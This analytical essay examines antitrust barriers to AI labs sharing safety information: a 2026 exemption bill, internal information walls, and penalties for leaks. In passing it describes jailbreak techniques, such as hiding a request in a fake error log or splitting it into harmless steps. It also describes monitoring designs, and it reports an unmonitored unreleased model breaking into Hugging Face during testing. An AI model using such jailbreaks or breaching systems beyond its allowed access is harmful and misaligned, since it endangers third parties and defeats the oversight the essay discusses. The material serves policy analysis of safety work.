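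Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. One antitrust expert quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an informal survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, thinks this decision may prevent courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety. Labs that share jailbreaks can largely avoid the problem, because a model that resists attacks is a better product, which is a benefit to competition. Labs that agree to delay their models have a much harder case, because they are restricting output and safety is their main justification.

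### The guidance that labs lost

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would judge a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects they would normally leave alone. One zone covered partners whose combined market share was 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place.

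*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies withdrew the guidelines because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had evolved. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

The leading labs probably lost less than this suggests. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped them, and the guidelines never bound courts or private plaintiffs. But the agencies have not replaced the guidelines, although they have asked for public comments on a new version.

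A lab can still ask the DOJ for a "business review" of a specific plan. The DOJ may answer that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't reveal its intentions. Even a favourable answer doesn't stop it from suing later, and a lab that gets no clear answer has drawn the DOJ's attention without gaining any assurance. A lab that has just found a dangerous jailbreak can't wait for a review, which often takes months, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who developed a forerunner of the 2026 bill at the Law Reform Institute.

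The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also offers some protection. It guarantees that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the agencies can limit any damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. The guarantee covers only partners with a contract, and the Just Security article argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving safety work. This is less of a problem for the Frontier Model Forum's members, who have already signed an agreement. But the Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, or exchanges of price, sales or marketing information that the research doesn't reasonably require.

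### From cyberattacks to AI risks

Companies once had similar worries about cybersecurity, because their lawyers had warned them that telling competitors about attacks might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC issued a statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing, but customers and state governments could still sue. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" (such as the network address an attack came from) and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes.

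Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers relevant AI safety research, while the Just Security article says it doesn't cover the current risks. Both could be right about different items, since the Act easily covers a report about hackers breaking into a lab's servers but doesn't easily cover a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would fill this gap. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, in the House the same day. The bill covers six kinds of risk:

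- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI, or developing it covertly, in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
- AI that substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI that disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to endanger security, public health or safety.
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
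- AI that improves AI, where this creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Unauthorised access to AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of those four countries.

A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen would qualify, but labs that shared one that makes a chatbot insult people would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law. The item on AI that improves AI would protect exchanges of some very valuable results, because a model that speeds up AI research would help its owner build its next model.

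#### How "exclusive" must the purpose be?

The bill would protect an exchange only if the labs acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks. However, it defines that phrase to allow an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. The bill contains no percentage or example to show what counts as insubstantial.

Efforts against distillation might not fit this definition, because they also protect the labs' sales. A judge could easily find that this commercial motive was more than insubstantial.

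A lab would also have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and that safety was its exclusive purpose. If a judge thought there was a 45% chance that safety was the exclusive purpose, the lab would lose this defence, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the exchange had violated antitrust law. In the UnitedHealth case, by contrast, the government had to prove that misuse was likely. The bill puts more of the burden on the companies, which hold most of the evidence.

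#### What changed between June and July?

Bob Latta, the main sponsor of the House bill, had drafted an earlier version in June. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows several differences from the July text:

| | 2015 cybersecurity law | June 2026 amendment | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may companies exchange? | Cyber threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Information and help concerning six AI risks | Much the same, with distillation added to the item on theft |
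| Must recipients have internal controls to keep the exemption? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What must be almost entirely for security? | No equivalent test | The use of the information | The action, such as the exchange |
| May companies agree to delay AI? | No | Yes, after notifying the DOJ and the FTC | Yes, after notifying the DOJ |

The change in the "exclusive purpose" test affects which lab bears the legal consequences of a leak. Under the June wording, a source lab might have lost its protection because the recipient's product team misused the information. The July wording focuses on why the labs exchanged the information, so later misuse would more clearly count against the recipient alone. This should make labs more willing to share, but it also gives a source lab less legal reason to check whether the recipient's barrier works.

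The July bill also gives the agencies less power. The June amendment would have removed the exemption if the DOJ or the FTC determined that the labs were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill gives the FTC no role. It lets the DOJ get an injunction against an exchange that violates antitrust law if the labs can't prove their purpose, or if the DOJ shows that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall.

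The 2015 law does not permit competitors to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. Both 2026 texts still exclude prices and costs, but no longer exclude customer lists or future plans. This change may be deliberate, because a lab can hardly warn its rivals about an unreleased model without revealing something about its plans. But it leaves the recipient's internal controls as the main protection against commercial use of those plans.

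### What would "reasonable internal controls" be?

Section 3(b) of the U.S. Senate bill sets two conditions for a recipient. It must use the information for a security purpose, and it must have implemented reasonable internal controls that limit use of the information for other purposes. The bill doesn't define these controls or require any agency to define them. The central clause of the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead reproduces, didn't mention such controls.

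The wording restricts the purposes for which a lab can use the information, so a lab could show a jailbreak to product engineers who needed it to repair a safeguard. But the controls have to limit what people can do with the information, so telling them not to misuse it may not be enough. Keeping a rival's test result from the pricing team is the most obvious way to limit what that team can do with it.

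The controls only have to "limit" other uses, not prevent them. A lab could therefore keep its protection after a leak, but it would lose that protection if it had no controls, even if nobody had misused the information. The duty on American brokers and investment managers works similarly.

But the SEC can inspect a broker and fine it for weak policies. Under the AI bill, a lab with no controls would break no rule, though it would lose a defence that it needs only if somebody brings an antitrust case. No agency would inspect the controls, and the source lab would have no right to see them. If a recipient copied a rival's training method and released a better model, the bill would do little to help the rival, because a better model usually increases competition.

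A judge would probably have to decide what was reasonable after something had gone wrong. The barriers that courts and regulators have already examined suggest some likely questions:

- Did the lab decide in advance what staff could do with each kind of information, such as jailbreaks and unreleased test results?
- Could anyone who advises on prices, products or release dates open the sensitive files? In *U.S. Steel*, the appeals court cared more about this kind of work than about a person's title.
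- Did the lab record who opened the files and check that staff obeyed the rules? Goldman Sachs had written policies and an alert system, and the SEC still penalised it for not enforcing them properly.
- Did the lab set up the controls before it received the information? The bill applies to a lab that "has implemented" controls, which leaves it unclear whether a late start would count.

The bill also leaves unclear who would have to prove that the controls were reasonable. Its burden-of-proof clause covers good faith and exclusive purpose but doesn't mention internal controls. A court would probably expect the lab to prove this too, since the lab is claiming the exemption and has the records.

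Which controls count as reasonable may depend on the lab's size. The Just Security article presents the bill as helping smaller developers, but at a startup with thirty employees, the same five people may work on both safety and the main product. A judge might accept weaker controls there. The startup would then keep its legal protection, but labs that sent it warnings would face a greater risk of leaks.

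Agreements to delay a model pose a more basic problem. The executives who set release dates would have to make these agreements, and would learn something about their rivals' plans in the process. The controls could only limit what those executives did next, for example by keeping them out of pricing decisions until the delay ended.

### Do labs need an exemption?

Supporters argue that fear of antitrust law already prevents useful conversations. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...", according to the Just Security article. His testimony is consistent with the April report that three labs were sharing information to *detect* distillation.

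Meserole's testimony is good evidence that lawyers have limited the Forum's discussions, but he represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge, so uncertainty about the law may be more of a problem than the law itself.

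Lab leaders have publicly disagreed about how much antitrust law restricts them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. They may have been thinking of different conversations, since sharing jailbreaks carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down AI development.

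Most of the opposition to an antitrust exemption concerns slowing down releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts whether labs needed special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily. The experts weren't asked about sharing warnings about jailbreaks, and their answers aren't a strong objection to it.

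Other critics distrust the companies' motives. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson thinks "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. This was his personal opinion, but it carries some weight because he had voted to keep the 2000 guidelines and so isn't hostile to all cooperation between competitors. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration had similarly criticized a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

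Congress could protect exchanges of information without protecting agreed delays. That would address much of the criticism and remove the part of the bill that most directly conflicts with keeping rivals' information away from executives who set release dates.

The bill's prospects look poor. In late August, FastDemocracy's page tracking H.R. 9914, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no action beyond the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and no vote has been reported since. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage earlier in the year. If H.R. 9914 hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

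### Customers sue over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers accuse the companies of violating section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs also want to represent other customers, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

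The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance, and OpenAI's later confirmation of talks with its rivals as proof that the companies went ahead. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. If courts accepted that argument, companies would have a reason not to ask whether cooperation was legal.

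The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since courts don't treat companies as conspirators just because each adjusts to what the others do. A company's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it committed to one. The case has no reported ruling yet.

The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, but if it continues, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the labs told one another. Suppose a lab had received a rival's warning in May and delayed its own model in June. If access records showed that nobody involved in the delay had seen the warning, they would help the lab argue that it acted alone. But if the executive who ordered the delay had read the warning the week before, the lab would have to rely on that executive's word that the lab acted alone.

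## Could a wall work inside an AI lab?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed on what a lab may do with a rival's safety information. The forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses, and a recipient may not use the information for anything else. The list doesn't say who may read the information, so it would let a head of product read a rival's test results as long as the lab used them only for safety. The unpublished agreement may be stricter.

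The brief also advises people who design sharing schemes to work out who needs access to what. One reason is that a warning may never reach the person who could act on it, because nobody has the job of receiving it. A wall makes this failure more likely.

### The nine permitted uses

The brief doesn't assign the uses to particular staff. This is a plausible division of the work:

| Permitted use | Could a separate safety team do it? | Who else would need to see something? |
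|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Yes | Nobody outside the security staff |
| Safe development of models | No | The people who train models |
| Incident response | Yes | Engineers on call need the plan, but not the rival's report |
| Model evaluations | Yes | Model trainers see how their own model scored |
| Safeguards | Partly | Model trainers, and the engineers who run the product's filters |
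| Safety research | Partly | Researchers who also work on capabilities |
| Safety guidance development | No | The executives who approve the lab's policies |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Mostly | Engineers who run the product's servers |
| Vulnerability assessments | Partly | Whoever has to repair the flawed system |

A separate team could do four of the nine with little help. Security staff can block an attacker without telling anyone which rival supplied the attacker's details. An evaluation team can turn a rival's description of a danger into a test and run it on the lab's own models. The trainers would learn only how their model did, although they might infer something about what the rival had found from an unusual new test.

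Safeguards are a mixed case because there are two main kinds. One is a filter, which reads a user's request or the model's answer and blocks dangerous ones. A safety team can build it alone because it is separate software. The other is the model's own ability to refuse dangerous requests, which requires training the model.

"Safety research" is the loosest of the nine descriptions. It covers research that promotes responsible development and makes independent tests of capabilities and safety possible, but it has no limiting phrase such as "for safety and security purposes only", as the other eight do. A researcher could read about a rival's method for making models follow instructions, use it to build a better assistant, and argue that this was safety research.

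#### Safe development

The hardest use to separate is "safe development of models". It includes using an AI model to write training examples (synthetic data) for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.

Suppose a rival reports that its model will help with a dangerous project if the user splits it into ten harmless-looking requests. A safety team could, without involving anyone else, have an AI model write 20,000 such conversations, each ending with the response the lab wants. But the people who do the fine-tuning then have to decide how many to mix with the examples that teach the model to write code or answer questions. If they add too few, the trick will still work, and if they add too many, the model will start refusing ordinary projects that happen to have ten steps. They find the balance by training several versions and comparing them,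 and when one refuses too much, they have to read the conversations to see why.

Buck and Anders of Redwood Research think the way labs combine safety training with capabilities training might be quite important for safety, and they point out that outsiders know little about it. These methods are also commercially sensitive, so a rival's information would reach some of the people who know most about how the lab makes its next product.

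The recipient's safety team could remove the rival's name and test scores from the data. That would be enough if the data described a jailbreak, because the trainers are supposed to use the rest, but not if it described a risky training method. The safety team could reasonably tell the trainers about the method under "safe development" so they can avoid it, and the trainers could then decide to try it.

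### Following a jailbreak through the lab

Suppose Lab B reports that its model will explain how to break into a company's network if the user hides the request inside a fake error log. Mei, on Lab A's safety team, tries the trick on Lab A's models, including an unreleased one. It works on two of them.

Several groups now need the details. The engineers who run A's filters have to block the trick without blocking system administrators who paste in real error logs. The trainers have to teach the next model to recognise it. The staff who investigate misuse have to search past conversations to see whether anyone has already used it. In a large lab, these groups could easily add up to 30 or 40 people, and some of them will work on the product. If each of them needed a lawyer's approval, A's models would stay exposed while they waited.

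All of them need the text of the attack, but none needs to know it came from B. The sensitive fact is that B's model has this weakness, which A's sales team could use against B. Mei can therefore pass on the attack and withhold the covering report, including any score from the Forum's jailbreak scale.

This protects B less than it seems. An engineer who has the text can try it on every rival's public model in a few minutes and see which ones fail. B can prevent this by fixing its model before it sends the report, but then A gets the warning later. If B sends the report first, A would have to forbid its staff to try the text on other labs' models. B could at least check whether they obeyed, because the attempts would show up in its records.

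So walling off the jailbreak itself would do more harm than good. Hiding where it came from is useful until B has fixed the flaw, but protects little after that.

### Following an unpublished hacking result

A test result from an unreleased model has fewer necessary readers, but some of them run the company.

OpenAI's Astra model recently had this kind of result. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told its rivals first.

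Suppose B has a result like this and tells A a month before publishing it. A's head of security can prepare for attackers who will soon have such a tool, for example by repairing known flaws faster. To do this, the head of security needs a rough description of the attacks and a rough date, though even that date is useful to a competitor. A's evaluation team can check whether A's own models have the same ability. It needs more detail, such as which tools B gave the model, because a model can look harmless when tested without the right ones.

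The result may also have to reach whoever controls A's computing power. During testing by OpenAI in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A warning from a rival with a similar model might have corrected that mistake, but only if it had reached the people who decided what to monitor.

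OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It needs about 20% more computing power, so a training run planned for 50 days would take about 60 on the same chips. Most safety teams couldn't impose that delay on their own. They would have to ask an executive who also wants the model finished and who would want to know the reason for the delay.

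A standing rule can spare a safety team from having to explain why a precaution is needed. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. If A had such a rule, its safety team could get the monitoring without mentioning B's result. But a standing rule only covers dangers the lab has already thought of, and the most valuable warnings are about dangers it hasn't thought of.

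A lab can't hide some responses to a rival's safety information. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. If A did the same a few days after hearing from B, many of its researchers would notice, and some would guess the reason.

At least a lab might not have to keep the secret for long. OpenAI began applying the new monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools on 7 August and described it publicly 11 days later. It may have disclosed this unusually quickly because the Hugging Face incident was already public. Still, a lab can probably keep a result among a few people for several weeks more easily than a bank can keep a borrower's secrets for years.

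### Executives and their safety frameworks

The executives who decide whether to release a model sit above the wall, as risk managers do in banks. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all give these executives reasons to look at what rivals are doing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this most openly. It makes special commitments for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as long as necessary to contain the risk of catastrophe. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the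 risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor has an individual precaution that is clearly better and no more costly to adopt, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise to delay.

Suppose Anthropic had delayed a model under the first commitment, and a rival then warned it in confidence that the rival's own unreleased model was just as capable. Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and could resume work without anyone having leaked the warning. It might not even have broken the Forum's purpose limit, because "safety guidance development" allows a lab to use shared information in internal policies and governance frameworks that directly concern safety. In Ding's model, a warning speeds up the lab that receives it because that lab wants to catch up, but here the warning could speed up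 Anthropic through its own safety policy.

But a wall that kept rivals' safety information from executives would also prevent Anthropic from meeting the second commitment, since it can't match precautions it doesn't know about. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and more sharing would help with that.

These clauses replaced a stricter promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic used to have a simple rule: it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the old policy, executives didn't need to know what rivals could do, so a wall would have been easier to maintain.

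Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether a release is safe enough. If similar models already have few safeguards, Google's release may add little risk. Google can make this comparison without confidential information. The framework also lets Google accept its protection against model theft if it matches what others apply to similar models. That comparison may require confidential information, because labs don't publish all the details of their security. Google reviews the framework at least once a year and can draw on "information shared through industry forums". The framework doesn't name the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum fits that description. Google's governance bodies then review the result, so information from rivals has an official path to senior managers.

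OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The weakness of a rival's safeguards may not be public, but if the rival had reported several serious jailbreaks through the Forum, OpenAI could treat those reports as evidence that the safeguards weren't comparable. A source lab might hesitate to report flaws that a competitor could cite as a reason to relax its own requirements. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

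One official could read rivals' warnings on behalf of the others. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about developing and releasing models on the basis of risk. That officer could read a rival's result and tell the chief executive only whether to go ahead. But an unexplained "no" would still reveal something, and a chief executive might not accept an expensive delay without a reason. The officer would also need to stay out of commercial planning, which is harder when the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy together.

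### Compartments, gossip and job changes

AI labs already keep some secrets from their own staff. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show its complete risk reports to all employees with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the content is sensitive enough to justify "greater internal compartmentalization". Everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

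Two hundred readers would be far too many for a rival's secret. Even if each reader had only a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, at least one leak that year would be almost certain. Anthropic has a good reason to want many readers, because employees who have seen the complete report can object if the public version is misleading. If a risk report relied on a rival's result, Anthropic would therefore have to either reveal that result to 200 people or leave out part of the report's reasoning.

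OpenAI's structure is less clear. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and hacking, and OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This could help a wall, because a rival's findings on hacking would need to reach only the hacking specialists. It could also weaken one if those specialists share a team with people who build products. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell.

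Buck and Anders think an ordinary technical employee can access more than half of the information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a lab's existing compartments wouldn't be enough to protect a rival's most sensitive results.

Secrets also spread between companies through informal talk. Buck often hears good gossip about one lab from friends at another, and researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. But Buck and Anders also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other labs already knew how to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. If so, one of the industry's most valuable ideas stayed inside one company even though its staff didn't realise how secret it was.

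Gossip also makes it harder to judge whether a wall is working. If A starts a project that resembles B's, A can say that its researchers heard about the idea at a party, and this may be true.

Researchers also change employers. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Duties of confidentiality still apply after someone leaves, but they are hard to enforce against a person who only remembers which approach worked. If Mei has handled warnings from all five of A's fellow members, she takes their secrets with her when she leaves, and B may not know that she read its report.

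A lab could require a waiting period before anyone who has read sensitive reports moves to capability research. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the conflict disclosures and similar cool-off periods that OpenAI has already accepted for the independent assessors who now work inside the company. A lab would probably have to pay its own staff to accept such limits, or the best researchers would avoid jobs that involve reading the reports.

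### AI assistants that read the files

A lab that restricts which employees may open a rival's report could still forget to restrict which software can read it. Labs use their own AI models extensively, and an assistant that answers employees' questions is more useful if it can search the company's documents.

The simplest failure occurs when the assistant can open files that its user can't. Ravi, a product manager at A, asks which hacking tests the next model should pass. The assistant finds B's report and includes B's result in its answer. Ravi never opened the report and may not know the answer came from it. A can prevent this by limiting the assistant to files that Ravi could open himself.

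That doesn't deal with notes and summaries. Suppose Mei writes a test plan after reading B's report and saves it in a shared folder. In the past, Ravi would probably never have come across it among thousands of other files. An assistant can search them all in seconds, so careless filing becomes much more dangerous. Brewer and Nash's write rule would stop Mei from saving the plan there, but it would also stop her from doing much of her job.

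Training is a bigger problem than search. If A trains its next internal model on employees' documents and messages, the model may learn B's result and could then reveal it to anyone who uses the model. A can delete a file or change its permissions in a minute, but it is difficult to remove one fact from a trained model or to prove that it has gone. The safe course is to exclude B's report, and every note and conversation that draws on it, from the training data. The Forum's published documents don't mention internal assistants, and it isn't known whether any member trains a model on such material.

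AI could also help to enforce a wall. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development and have AI models search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. A similar system might flag an employee who opened a rival's report and proposed a very similar project a few days later. But it would have to read almost everything on both sides of the wall, and anyone who could question it freely would have access to that information too.

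One advantage an assistant has over Mei is that it forgets what it read if A deletes the assistant's working session and keeps no memory of it.

### How far do the labs trust each other?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the findings that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, so each had to trust the other not to misuse its access. But they tested only models that were already public, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and they planned from the start to publish the findings. So neither had to trust the other to keep an unreleased result from its product team.

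At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew a different OpenAI team's access to Claude. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

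Anthropic enforced a purpose limit against a direct competitor and kept the safety work going. It could do this because OpenAI was using a model on a service that Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could monitor the use and shut it off. Once a lab sends a rival a document, it can't monitor or stop the rival's use of it.

Meta's investment in Scale AI drew a much sharper reaction. Scale prepared training data for several competing labs, so it knew a good deal about what each was trying to teach its models. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale promised it wouldn't give Meta its customers' confidential information. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although it had been reducing that work for some time.

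Nobody had shown that any information had reached Meta. The customers left because a competitor now owned nearly half of Scale and employed its former chief executive, and a promise didn't reassure them. UnitedHealth's rivals were in a similar position but had kept using Optum. One likely reason is that other companies could prepare training data, so leaving Scale was fairly easy. A lab that leaves the Forum's exchange has nowhere else to buy warnings about its rivals' jailbreaks. Google's departure is therefore stronger evidence that it distrusted Scale than a lab's continued membership is that it trusts the exchange.

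### Would a strict wall defeat the purpose?

A wall could plausibly work better in an AI lab than in a bank. The Forum describes its agreement as deliberately narrow, so a lab receiving information can assign each subject to a few specialists. The most sensitive items, unpublished capability results, are probably rare, though the Forum has released no figures. A bank's staff handle clients' secrets every day, whereas a lab might have to protect only a handful of these results a year, most of them for a few weeks.

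The labs also expect to keep dealing with one another. Besides the Forum's exchange, three of them are planning the joint standards body that The Information reported on. A lab that exploits a warning risks losing future ones. If A values B's future warnings at $30 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that B would detect misuse and stop sending them, the expected cost of misuse is $3 million. Few jailbreaks would be worth that much to A's sales team. But a result that helped A decide how to spend $100 million on a training run could be worth far more, so the threat of losing warnings is weakest for the items that most need protection. The threat also works only on people who care about the exchange, and the PwC case showed that a team with its own targets may not.

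A strict wall could make safety information useless, because the information helps only when somebody uses it to change a model, a filter or a plan. The Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, so some of the information, or at least the conclusions from it, must have reached the people who build and run the models. A lab that confined all of it to a small team could truthfully tell its rivals that nothing had leaked, but it would still be selling a model with flaws it knew about.

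A strict wall would also affect who reads the reports. The people best able to understand a rival's hacking result are often those who train models for similar tasks. If A bars them, its sealed team may not see why the warning matters. If A lets one of them in and then keeps that person away from capability research, it loses a valuable researcher for months. That loss hurts a small developer more than a large company, which adds another difficulty to the Forum's plan to admit new firms.

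A workable arrangement would send jailbreaks quickly to everyone who could help block them, without the source lab's name and with a rule limiting what they could be used for. Capability results would go to a few named people in security and evaluation, who would ask for specific precautions and explain as little as possible. An executive would see the result only if those precautions cost too much for anyone else to approve.

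This arrangement does not protect a training method, because the people who could use the method for safety are the same people who could copy it. A wall that kept it from them would leave it with readers who had no use for it. The source lab does better to leave the method out of the report, unless the method is dangerous enough that other labs must learn to avoid it.

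## How could outsiders check a wall, and what could replace it?

A lab could promise to show rivals' reports only to the people who need them, but its rivals would have to take its word for it. Researchers were able to test German banks' walls by looking at the banks' trades, but research decisions leave no similar record. A lab may drop a project or move people to another team because of a conversation that nobody wrote down.

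A lab also makes too few large decisions for statistics to reveal a leak. An investigator would need about 400 independent trades to detect one like the German leak. At 12 large projects a year, a lab would take about 33 years to make that many decisions.

Even a suspicious resemblance proves little, because rival labs read the same papers and often reach the same idea independently. Suppose Lab A has a 30% chance of starting a project like Lab B's within three months if it learns nothing from B's report, and a 60% chance if the report leaks to its researchers. If one report in ten leaks, seeing such a project should raise B's estimate of the chance of a leak from 10% to only 18%, so B would be wrong more than four times out of five if it accused A every time.

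### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose A receives 40 items from its rivals in a year, one in ten leaks to its competitive teams, and outsiders have a 5% chance of finding and proving each leak. The chance that they find at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^40 ≈ 18%.

A would leak four items in an average year, but outsiders would have only about an 18% chance of finding out in any given year. If A cares only about expected profit, 18% of the penalty must exceed the year's gain from leaks to deter it, so the penalty must be more than about 5.5 times that gain. If leaks earn A $10 million a year, the penalty must exceed about $55 million.

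These inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Items a year | Share that leak | Chance of finding each leak | Chance of finding any | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 5% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25.5 |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 2% | 5% | 4% | 25.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 40 |

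The multiple is higher for a lab that rarely leaks, but the penalty in dollars is similar. If A leaked 2% of items instead of 10%, it might gain $2 million a year instead of $10 million, and the penalty would be 25.5 times $2 million, or $51 million. More simply, if outsiders find one leak in twenty, the penalty has to be about 20 times what a lab gains from one leak. That could be a huge sum for an unpublished result that guides a large training run.

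Much smaller penalties would deter leaks if outsiders detected more of them. Morgan Stanley paid about 1.8 times what it had earned from its leaks. A penalty of that relative size would be just about enough if outsiders found one leak in five, but far too small if they found one in twenty.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent and equally easy to find, that A pays one penalty a year no matter how many leaks are found, and that nobody punishes an innocent lab. It also assumes that leaks are deliberate. A penalty can't stop Mei, on A's safety team, from forgetting where an idea came from, though it might persuade A to spend more on its wall.

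It isn't clear who would impose such a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum's published list of permitted uses comes with no audit, access log or penalty for misuse. The labs could write damages into their agreement, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a party instead of estimating the other side's loss. A regulator might therefore have to impose a multiple of 5.5.

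### What could an inspector find?

An access log could show that Ravi, a product manager, opened B's report, or that an AI assistant retrieved it for him. The log would be more convincing if A couldn't edit it. For example, the Forum could keep the report on its own server and make A's readers log in there. But no log would show that Mei told Ravi about the report over lunch.
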